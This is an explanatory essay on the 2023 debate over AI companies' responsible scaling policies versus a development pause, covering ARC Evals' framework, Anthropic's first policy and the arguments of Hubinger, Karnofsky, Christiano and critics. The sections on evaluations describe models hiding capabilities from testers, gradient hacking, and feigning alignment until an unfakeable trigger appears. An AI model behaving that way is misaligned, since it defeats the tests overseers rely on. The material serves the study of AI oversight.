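# Conditional commitments or a pause: the 2023 debate over responsible scaling policies

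## What was being proposed in 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI company publishes which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would stop building more capable models until those safeguards improve. The first one appeared in September 2023. Six months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter simply asking AI labs to stop at once. That autumn, people who took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously argued over which to ask for. Holden Karnofsky and Evan Hubinger both defended RSPs in October, Hubinger in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*, while advocates of a pause feared that the policies would delay the halt they wanted. Both "pause" and "RSP" meant several things at the time, so the original documents are important for understanding what was proposed.

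### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter allowed for other AI research to continue and urged labs to make their existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

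The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A week later Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify the pause. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause was to last at least six months. The signatories did not say what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by September, and they set no explicit resumption condition, meaning a statement of what a paused developer must show before it may continue.

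No pause followed. Six months later, work on advanced AI was still moving quickly, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), but political concern about AI had grown. Voters were expressing their fears in polls, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology executives, and the British government was preparing a summit on the most advanced models for 1 and 2 November. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said companies had refused to stop because they were competing with each other, but he still considered the letter a success, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had been "virtue signaling" and had hurt their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

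By 21 September, the Future of Life Institute was asking for something different. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), published that day, recommended registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe. In it, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI companies admitted a pause might be necessary but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published an answer of sorts two days earlier.

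### ARC Evals and the five parts of an RSP

Anthropic took the idea from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and was renamed METR in December 2023. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, supplied much of the content. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky recalled working with the group to develop and pitch the basic idea. ARC Evals published its own account on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy came out.

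METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) divides a good policy into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. One of its examples is a language model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer first sets limits by naming the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe. One might be that the model can guide a would-be terrorist through biology protocols in detail. The developer then lists the protections such a model would need. Nobody inside or outside the company should be able to get the model's help with a weapon, and security should be good enough to stop a thief from taking the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and bypassing the restrictions.

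Evaluation is the testing procedure, which has to catch early warning signs promptly. ARC Evals meant what later sections call capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it tried. Response is the promise to stop if protections are inadequate. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to avoid deploying the model, even to its own staff. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was adequate. Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the company is following the policy, and how the company avoids changing the policy hastily or secretly.

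These policies are sets of conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays if they are not. If a model had the potential to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research and so bring such a model closer, ARC Evals thought that adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and that a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely until those advances were made.

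ARC Evals hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate enough, development would halt when they showed danger and otherwise continue. The group conceded that such accuracy was far from certain, since the science of these tests was very new. It predicted that within a few months more than one developer would have a reasonably strong first policy, and that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies. Regulators could later draw on the companies' experience and hire people who had it.

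People disagreed from the start about how far RSPs were meant to replace other measures. In its September text, ARC Evals had called them "a pragmatic middle ground". On 26 October, after complaints from readers, METR dropped that phrase and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. According to a footnote, METR was worried that readers might think it considered conditional pauses as good as an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve an immediate one globally and reliably.

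### The escape clause

A company that keeps such a promise may fall behind its rivals. ARC Evals acknowledged that RSPs could even increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. To address this, it proposed an escape clause that would let a company continue despite its policy if less careful rivals were racing ahead. Pause advocates later emphasized this clause in their arguments.

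METR would allow a company to continue scaling "in some scenarios" if it met two conditions. The company must believe that the risks from other developers' continued scaling are "unacceptably high", and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing them, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". It must also keep working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to all developers, including itself.

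The company must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It must make clear that AI systems, including its own, now pose catastrophic risks that are "immediate (not future hypothetical)", and it remains accountable for the decision to proceed. The clause does not require the company to tell the public, and ARC Evals did not specify which scenarios would qualify.

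### Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and the company has since replaced it several times. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorts safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. People also used the numbers for models, so an "ASL-3 model" is one capable enough to need ASL-3 safeguards.

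ASL-1 was for systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no significant help beyond what a search engine could. The ASL-2 safeguards were mostly things Anthropic already did or had promised the White House. The company would publish a report on each significant new model, train models to refuse harmful requests, screen for misuse, defend the weights against opportunistic attackers, and test for signs of ASL-3.

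A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic counted abilities that someone could bring out with further work for under 1% of the original training cost, because a thief could remove a model's trained refusals for less than that. It also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

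Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the weights, and expensive for states to do so. Before deploying one, even internally, it had to have world-class experts test the model, and they had to fail to get meaningful help towards a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. It expected these requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to restrict it within a year or two.

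Anthropic's policy set out a precise test for self-copying, with five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm, run by a language model, that would spread to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the alarm threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic would run its evaluations every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to set the threshold about sixfold below the level of real concern, so that a model that crossed the threshold between two tests would still be below that level. Anthropic had not yet settled on comparable tests for misuse.

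On stopping, Anthropic committed itself to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with what the level in question demanded. If an alarm went off and the next level's security was ready, training could continue. If it was not, training had to pause while staff worked out what the result meant:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
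- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

This would be a unilateral pause, in which one company stops while its competitors continue. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and existing customers would keep the models they had. In its announcement, Anthropic described the pause as temporary and as an incentive to solve the safety problem, since it would have to do so before scaling further.

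Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 because it thought it was too early to do so with any confidence, but it promised to define the level before training an ASL-3 model. It compared the whole approach to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, be able to replicate in the real world and avoid shutdown, or greatly speed up a hostile AI programme. The safeguards might include security against theft by state-level attackers and an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its overseers, though nobody then knew how to make such a case.

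The board could change the policy after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy also included an exception, narrower than ARC Evals' escape clause. Anthropic could foresee substantially loosening the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in defence. An ordinary competitor moving too fast would not obviously qualify. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

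### Kinds of pause

While these documents were appearing, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In *AI Pause Debate Week* (2023), he wrote that the March letter was unlikely to stop anything but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023), reporting that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but that they could not agree on what "pause" meant.

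One contributor, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, distinguished iterative deployment from a conditional pause. Under iterative deployment, developers treat AI like most other technologies. They release a system, watch for harms, fix them, and keep a way of withdrawing it, but nothing obliges them to stop in advance. Under a conditional pause, regators make developers halt when a model reaches a set level of riskiness in standard tests, with a margin for error, and let them resume once they have shown that the danger will not arise. In the researcher's example, drawn from ARC Evals' work, a developer might have to stop when its model could do 80% of the subtasks of self-replication with 80% reliability. An RSP applies the same logic as this proposed law but binds only the company that writes it.

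An unconditional temporary pause bans every model above a certain level of computing power, regardless of test results. The limit has to fall over time because the resources needed to build something catastrophic also fall, by a factor of roughly three a year on the researcher's assumption. The ban ends when a better system of rules replaces it, or when the limit falls so low that somebody breaks it. A permanent pause also forbids new training methods, better chips and other research that would bring advanced AI closer. The researcher thought this might be the best outcome if combined with a single, closely watched government project, but set it aside as unrealistic.

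Of the remaining options, the researcher preferred the conditional pause. It would start later, so safety researchers could study more powerful models in the meantime, and clearer evidence of danger might by then have built the political will for a longer halt. It also wouldn't require anyone to give up what they were already doing. The researcher granted that a flat ban is easier to explain and carry out, and harder to game.

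Nobody in the debate would defend the letter's own request. According to Alexander, many participants had signed it, but as a compromise between positions they actually held. Most people expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway. Hardware would keep improving during the halt, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended, an effect known as compute overhang. If only the careful companies or countries paused, they would fall behind the rest.

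David Manheim proposed halting AI development until governments had built an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to vet the most advanced models. Rob Bensinger argued for a total stop, which Alexander estimated might gain a few decades. Nora Belrose opposed any pause because she expected research to move to countries and illegal labs that cared less about safety. Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary ban might never end, as had happened with the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Manheim said afterwards that many opponents of a pause had argued against something its supporters were not proposing.

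The table compares an RSP, as ARC Evals and Anthropic described it, with an immediate pause on the lines of the March letter.

| | Responsible scaling policy | Immediate pause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt | A capability evaluation reveals a dangerous ability that the company's safeguards cannot yet handle | No test result; training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 stops at once |
| Who must prove what | Testers must find warning signs before anything stops; the company must then have the required safeguards in place, or show that the test was too cautious | Nobody has to demonstrate danger first; labs and outside experts must produce audited protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
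| Who is bound | Each company that adopts a policy, subject to any escape clause | All AI labs, by agreement or by government moratorium |
| What ends it | The company has the next level's safeguards in place, replaces a faulty test, or invokes an escape clause | The letter gives a minimum of six months and no explicit condition; Manheim would wait for a working regulator |

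## The case for conditional commitments, October 2023

Evan Hubinger's essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, came out on 14 October 2023, less than four weeks after Anthropic's first policy took effect. He began by disclosing that he was a research scientist at Anthropic, where he deliberately built misaligned models so that researchers could study them, and that he had helped draft the company's policy. Before that he had spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI.

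Hubinger was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, because they were building public support for regulation, but he complained that they had no coherent policy to offer. A company or a government could adopt an RSP straight away, and he thought the fate of RSPs might depend on public support that autumn.

### Which tests Hubinger trusted

Hubinger's proposal depends on a distinction he had drawn in an earlier post, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), between capability evaluations, the kind ARC Evals had in mind, and safety evaluations, which test whether and when a model would try to do something harmful. He thought developers could already do capability evaluations well but did not yet know how to do safety evaluations.

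The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions and record the answers. Hubinger expected this to fail with advanced models, because a model that knows it is being tested can give whatever answers serve its goals. Testers could not count on disguising the test either, because a model could behave well until it saw something they are unable to fake, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor. Given the factors, the model could check them by multiplying.

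Extra training gets round this problem for capabilities. To find out whether a model has the knowledge to help build a biological weapon, testers write a large set of multiple-choice questions, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If the model hides what it knows, it gets questions wrong during training, and the training pushes it towards the right answers. To keep hiding its knowledge, the model would have to predict how training would change it and arrange its thinking to prevent the change, which Hubinger called gradient hacking. He considered this so difficult that testers could trust the method until models were well beyond human ability, unless developers did something like giving a model access to its own weights.

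Some tasks, such as renting cloud computers and training other models on them, have no answer key. To find out whether a model can do them, testers may have to let it try and reward it when it succeeds. A model could then hide its ability by never succeeding, which would leave nothing to reward. Hubinger suggested first training the model on human examples, even weak ones, so that it would sometimes succeed.

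Neither method helps much with safety evaluations. Training a model to do a task shows testers what it can do, but little about what it would choose to do without that training. A model that only pretended to share its developers' goals could pass by behaving well whenever someone was watching. Hubinger therefore wanted developers to prove that they understood a model's internals well enough to detect such pretence, perhaps through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. Nobody knew how to measure that kind of understanding. His post names the assumption that each type of test depends on, and for this one he put three question marks.

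In October, Hubinger wrote that developers could do capability evaluations "reliably and robustly" with enough careful engineering. David Krueger objected in November that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model, for example by connecting it to tools. Hubinger conceded that his statement was "probably" too strong. He suggested that developers could keep their largest models in-house, or give them only to partners whose tools they could test. This would work, but a company would have to give up sales because of an ability that nobody has yet observed.

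### From company policies to binding law

Hubinger then described one way that things could go well, which he did not present as a forecast:

1. AI companies publish RSPs, with targets for safety, alignment and security that they must meet before they resume scaling.
2. While models are too weak to seize control from humans, capability evaluations do almost all the work. Every policy admits that nobody yet knows what would show a more powerful model to be safe.
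3. Governments see these policies in use and base strict regulation on them.
4. Before anyone needs it, researchers discover how to test whether developers understand a model.
5. Governments make this test compulsory for any model that might be able to take over.
6. Companies that reach this point either pass the test or remain blocked, in which case they move resources from scaling to interpretability.

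Companies could only start this process, and its success also depended on legislators taking it up and researchers solving an open problem in time. When a reader objected to the assumption that researchers would solve it, Hubinger agreed that his plan would fail if nobody did, but said that every success story then available had a similar gap.

The plan also requires abilities to grow gradually enough for tests to detect warning signs before a model becomes dangerous. Hubinger thought a little continuity in that growth would be enough if companies kept testing during training and limited how far each model could exceed the last one they had shown to be safe. He would have been very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial existential risk. If it did, he wrote, "we've mostly already lost", since no regulation was anywhere near ready.

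His reasons for preferring this route were mostly political. American presidents who get a law through Congress tend to find the next one easier, and he expected early RSPs, even with admitted holes, to build influence in the same way. Governments are also good at dealing with an industry where 80% of companies follow a safety standard and the rest do not. RSPs restrict a model only when it has an ability that could lead to harm, so their supporters can say exactly what they are trying to prevent. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can agree to RSPs without giving anything up, because if they are right the restrictions will never take effect.

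He also thought it hardly mattered which dangerous abilities companies measured, because such abilities tend to rise together. Testers could choose the ones policymakers found easiest to understand, and change course if the correlation turned out to be weak. One commenter expected companies to weaken the correlation themselves by suppressing the abilities that the tests measured.

Conditional commitments were also attractive because their strictest terms would apply only to models that did not exist yet, and companies and governments give up possible future gains more willingly than present ones. This explains why a company would sign, but it is a poor reason to expect the company to keep its word once the terms apply and the gains are immediate.

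### The resumption condition

Hubinger mainly argued that anyone who wants a pause, and not a permanent stop, must have some idea of what would end it. He wrote that they should "just advocate for that condition being baked into RSPs!" He did not think anyone had worked out what the condition should be. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied within hours that the March letter did ask for a condition, which was that the pause should not end until developers had shown that scaling was safe. When another commenter offered to defend the letter's request for a pause of at least six months, Hubinger asked how much longer than six months it should last, and when it would end.

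Under the March letter, developers would stop first and could continue only after showing that the risk is low, whereas under an RSP they continue until a test reveals danger. A pause and an RSP could therefore contain the same resumption condition, word for word, and still lead to opposite decisions about the same model. If a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, it waits under the pause but goes ahead under the RSP, unless the policy counts an unclear result as an alarm. An RSP could have an alarm so sensitive that existing models set it off, which would amount to an immediate pause, but a company would have to agree to it.

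Under a voluntary policy, the company itself decides whether the condition for resuming has been met. Aguirre pointed out that a company in this position is under competitive pressure to resume as quickly as possible, and wanted developers to have to convince outside bodies first. Hubinger partly addressed this problem. He wanted companies to commit to something like an external auditor for capability evaluations, and he wanted governments to impose RSPs on every lab, preferably stricter ones. Until governments did so, pause advocates who took his advice would be leaving the decision to the company, which had the most to gain from resuming.

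That party could also rewrite the condition. Anthropic described its policy from the start as a framework that "will evolve over time", and its board could amend it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July of that year. Legislators can also change a law, but a company cannot change one alone.

Hubinger's own proposal left unfinished the condition for resuming work on the models that most worried pause advocates. He wanted RSPs to contain "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety test for models capable of takeover would go, because he thought any test of understanding written in 2023 would be too easy to game. Similarly, one commenter who favoured a pause wanted it to last until scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, but said that nobody could yet turn that into a benchmark. Another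 suggested that a policy could name three researchers known for their caution and require two of them to approve any future test. A company could have written that rule into its policy in 2023, and it would also have settled who would judge.

The argument therefore works well against people who want a pause but have not thought about how it would end. It does not address objections to letting companies continue developing AI in the meantime, or to letting them judge their own results.

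Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a full stop with no condition for resuming, but did not think it "(yet) realistic", because companies and governments would have to give up too much of what they already had for a measure with no early wins and no visible link to a particular risk. He thought RSPs with thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet" would still be the best way to get a full stop. But companies would have much less reason to sign such a policy, because they could no longer expect to continue.

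### Karnofsky's preferred pause

In *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October 2023, Holden Karnofsky said he would stop AI development immediately if the decision were his. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and had spent much of the previous few months promoting RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Greg Colbourn, who wanted an immediate stop, wondered how far these ties explained Karnofsky's support for RSPs.

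Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10% and 90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. His argument depends only on the lower end of that range, which he himself summarized as "above 10%". He also saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI, which would change the world radically and very fast, would arrive within a few years. In that case, he did not think the world could prepare in time. He thought that good enough information security might take years to build, that alignment needed scientific breakthroughs whose timing was unpredictable, and that even decades might not be enough.

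If everyone shared his views, governments would impose a global pause. It would halt general improvements in AI beyond the state of the art, including larger language models; the building of more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips; and work on algorithms that could contribute significantly to general improvements. People could still work on narrow applications, or on making models harder to misuse.

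The pause would end when it was clear how developers could go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would start again before they went beyond that distance. Karnofsky thought the world might reasonably spend decades either paused or taking small steps between pauses. Like Aguirre's, his condition for resuming development is a standard of evidence, not a test that anyone could run.

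He had not held this view a few years earlier. By 2023, he thought that researchers could learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models, and that it was hard to rule out that a modestly larger model would be catastrophically dangerous. Better ways of using a finished model could also make it that dangerous. If someone stole a model and it spread widely, people might make it more dangerous later, so training a model even slightly larger than the best current ones added to the risk.

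### Partial pauses

What held Karnofsky back was the fear that campaigners would ask for this global pause and get something else. He described four kinds of partial pause:

- **Some countries only.** Many researchers might move to places without a pause and carry on there.
- **Large training runs only.** Hardware, algorithms and methods for improving finished models would keep advancing. Progress after the ban could then be extraordinarily fast, with a more intense international race. The ban might end because developers found a way of scaling that it did not cover, because governments accepted weak safeguards that looked good, or because people decided that its supporters had "cried wolf".
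- **Rules full of loopholes.** Compliance would depend on honour. People worried about the risks might leave AI development altogether while the less worried raced ahead, so that safety work fell further behind.
- **No regulation, or regulation aimed at the wrong thing.** A government might restrict the release of language models but not their training, for example. Here too the cautious might drop out and leave the field to others.

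Karnofsky found it hard to say whether such measures would be good or bad overall, and considered two hypothetical American cases. In one, Congress bans training runs above roughly the size of the best current models. The ban has broad public support, and the implicit aim is to keep it until scientists have a convincing way to limit the risks. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no sign of enforcement abroad, and no limits on hardware or algorithms. He thought the ban would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat, and he hoped that enforcement would improve from there.

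In the other case, a president pauses scaling by executive order. Enforcement is patchy, hardware and algorithms keep improving, and the next president from the other party is likely to cancel the order. He thought this would be bad, but he had little confidence in either verdict.

Neither the ban by Congress nor the executive order restricts hardware or algorithms. They differ in that the ban has public support and a good chance of lasting until someone understands the risks, while the order has neither. A pause advocate could therefore meet much of Karnofsky's concern by seeking a law with broad support, without first winning the global agreement he would have preferred.

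### A coalition for pausing later

Karnofsky did not expect enough support for his preferred pause. Some people found the risks far-fetched. Others took them seriously but thought that safety research would keep up, and that it would go better with more advanced models to study. Still others thought the risks fairly small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Ryan Greenblatt thought the public might support a pause on scaling, but that a halt to hardware lasting more than ten years would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia and eliminate many jobs.

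Karnofsky argued that all these people could support an RSP because they could agree that certain test results would justify stopping, even if they disagreed about how likely those results were. He thought the most valuable step was to establish that the world should prepare for a pause at all. People who accepted one set of conditions could add stricter ones later, and a wider consensus would make it easier to pass good laws. He also thought the best regulation would be very hard to design, so he wanted companies to make a first attempt and learn from its faults. He had in mind a compromise with people less worried than himself, and did not discuss what would persuade those who were more worried to accept it.

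He knew that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, and either decline to regulate or copy them into law. He therefore wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He expected lawmakers to treat industry policies as a minimum if there were strong political support for going further than companies wanted. Without that support, he thought that having conditional pauses in industry standards at all would be a major gain. He said that opposing an improvement because people might mistake it for a solution felt "icky" to him.

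This reasoning is sound if political support does not depend on RSPs. But the worry was that RSPs would reduce that support by reassuring people, a possibility Karnofsky's two scenarios leave out. His remedy was for supporters of RSPs to be open about the policies' limits, as he was trying to be.

### Christiano, and where the three differed

Paul Christiano, who had designed much of the RSP idea, published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) the same month. He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would probably not adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. He estimated that very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. When a reader doubted this, Christiano explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI.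 His estimate therefore applies to law modeled on RSPs and is not evidence that company promises alone would achieve the same reduction.

Christiano and Karnofsky both said that a well-enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further. Christiano was ambivalent about a pause in the United States alone. He expected AI development to make up some of the lost time afterwards, though he did not know whether that would be closer to 10% or 90%, and he thought a year's delay in 2023 would be much less valuable than a year's delay later. Hubinger wrote that he also favoured pausing or stopping, but he saw RSPs as the best way to do it, while Karnofsky saw them as a compromise.

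They also disagreed about the immediate danger. Karnofsky thought even a slightly larger model added to the risk, while Hubinger was fairly relaxed about the next generation of models. Christiano saw a small but real risk before models reached Anthropic's ASL-3. He would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter protection around any system larger than LLaMA, Meta's language model. But he thought worried people had to persuade governments and companies first, and could not shift the burden of proof onto developers "by fiat".

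The most practical disagreement for campaigners was over how to spend their time. Hubinger said the energy going into protests and letters to Congress would be better spent on getting good RSPs. Karnofsky had not decided whether to campaign for any particular policy himself, but he thought at least someone should be campaigning for a pause, if only to find out how many people would join.

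## The objections of pause advocates and the replies

Critics of RSPs said the policies would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and Christiano, Karnofsky, Hubinger and METR agreed. Critics also said RSPs would delay a pause, or make one less likely, by persuading politicians and the public that companies had the danger under control. Supporters rejected this second claim. In October 2023 nobody had much evidence about it, because only one company had a policy and it was about a month old.

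### Silence about a pause

On 24 October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. It accused many of their colleagues in AI safety of hiding their beliefs. Leahy and Alfour said these people privately thought that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if progress continued. Yet they promoted RSPs in public. As a result, Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that they were in a minority even among people who were worried about AI.

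They called this lying, which they defined broadly enough to include hiding a belief when doing so would predictably mislead people. They said the motive was personal influence, and that the "loudest silence" was Christiano's.

Most of their evidence came from private conversations, which outsiders could not check, but they also had two public examples. On a podcast on 6 October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's RSP and described a pause as an "extreme position" that did not make much sense to him. The original version of ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and presented them as a middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing.

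Christiano replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. Hubinger wrote under the same post that he would press a button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years if he had one. Three days after the accusation, Karnofsky wrote publicly that he would prefer a global pause. Leahy and Alfour were right that leading supporters of RSPs would have preferred a halt, but these three said so openly.

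Hubinger did not agree that there was a duty to campaign for a pause. He thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying that climate change was a real danger, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. A reader of Leahy and Alfour's post on the EA Forum pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20.

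Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Leahy and Alfour had misdescribed the beliefs of the people they criticized. He thought many of those people expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. He roughly estimated that the risk of catastrophe was 35% and that good RSPs could reduce it to under 5% if a regulator required them.

Greenblatt also complained that the post treated a halt to larger training runs and a halt to all AI progress as the same thing. He doubted that the narrower halt would help much, because hardware and algorithms would continue to improve. He thought an adequate halt would mean asking the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC to "mostly shut down". In his view, a major reason people did not simply call for a pause was that it was hard to work out which kind would be better than a good RSP. He did agree that people and companies should state plainly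 how dangerous they thought AI was and what policy they would ideally want.

An anonymous group called ControlAI campaigned against RSPs in London before the government's AI Safety Summit. It hired a truck to circle Parliament Square with a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. The back of the truck carried the words "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control".

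Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, took this as an attack on him and thought the group should have asked his permission. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the quotations were fair but worried that people might assume those pictured agreed with the rest of the campaign. Neyman also asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection with the group, which was reasonable because they were demanding openness from others. Some time after 18 October, ControlAI added to its website that its director was Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture.

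### Comparison with other dangerous industries

Simeon Campos had spent ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, and had studied safety rules in the nuclear industry. On 25 October he argued that RSPs left out basic steps that other dangerous industries take. He said a company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, stating both likelihood and severity. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs with a theoretical chance of core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The company should then search systematically for things that could go wrong, estimate the risk of each, and make changes until it can show that each is within the limit. In his view, a company that understands its system too poorly to show this has failed.

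RSPs set thresholds for what a model can do, without saying how likely a disaster would be once a model reached them. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without a number, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had been careless or unlucky. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold at which most people with a life sciences degree could use a model to work on bioweapons about as well as a specialist with a doctorate. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of those graduates could.

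Campos's second complaint was that companies tested only for dangers they had already thought of. Engineers had not expected the failures at Chernobyl or Fukushima, and he saw nothing in the policies that would reveal unexpected dangers, such as those that might come from several abilities in combination.

He also attacked ARC Evals' escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", arguing that every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version.

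Campos informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how well people could then measure capabilities. Several put it above 1%, and the highest figure was 5%. He did not publish a method or say how many people he had asked. But Greenblatt said he was not very worried about ASL-3 in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue with Habryka.

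Campos wanted a proper risk assessment. An independent body would choose forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a representative range of views. They would estimate how likely countries such as Russia or North Korea were to steal an ASL-3 model, what would follow if they did, and how likely a catastrophic accident was before the tests for ASL-4 gave a warning. The method would be public, and so would the results unless they were too sensitive.

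He proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each would begin by stating that the company had adopted it alone, during a race, and that governments should not copy it into law. It would also link to a list of sufficient measures, which companies could promise to follow if every other large developer did so under reliable enforcement.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wanted outsiders to estimate the risk. The British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies before the summit, and Soares reviewed the answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He gave every company he reviewed an F, though some got a much higher F than others. He suggested having a panel of independent actuaries estimate the risk, since every company would claim to be careful enough. In theory, a company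 would pay the public a premium for endangering them.

Such panels would reveal the disagreement but could not easily resolve it. Karnofsky's own range for the risk was 10% to 90%. With so much uncertainty, whoever chose the panel would largely decide whether a company passed.

Hubinger found Campos's critique "very frustrating" because most of it argued that existing RSPs were insufficient, which he already accepted. He thought the question was whether putting RSPs into law early would make it easier or harder to get better rules later. He expected new opportunities to regulate to come in quick succession as AI became more important to the economy. Campos had said there was too little time to revise weak rules before the risk rose, and had asked for an example of any industry that had substantially strengthened such a framework within five years. Aviation had done it, but over decades and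 after many crashes.

Karnofsky replied to Campos that industry standards often take years to revise, but that individual companies usually update their policies faster. This addresses the worry about speed but is no reason to think the revisions would make the policies stricter.

### Strong policies and weak ones

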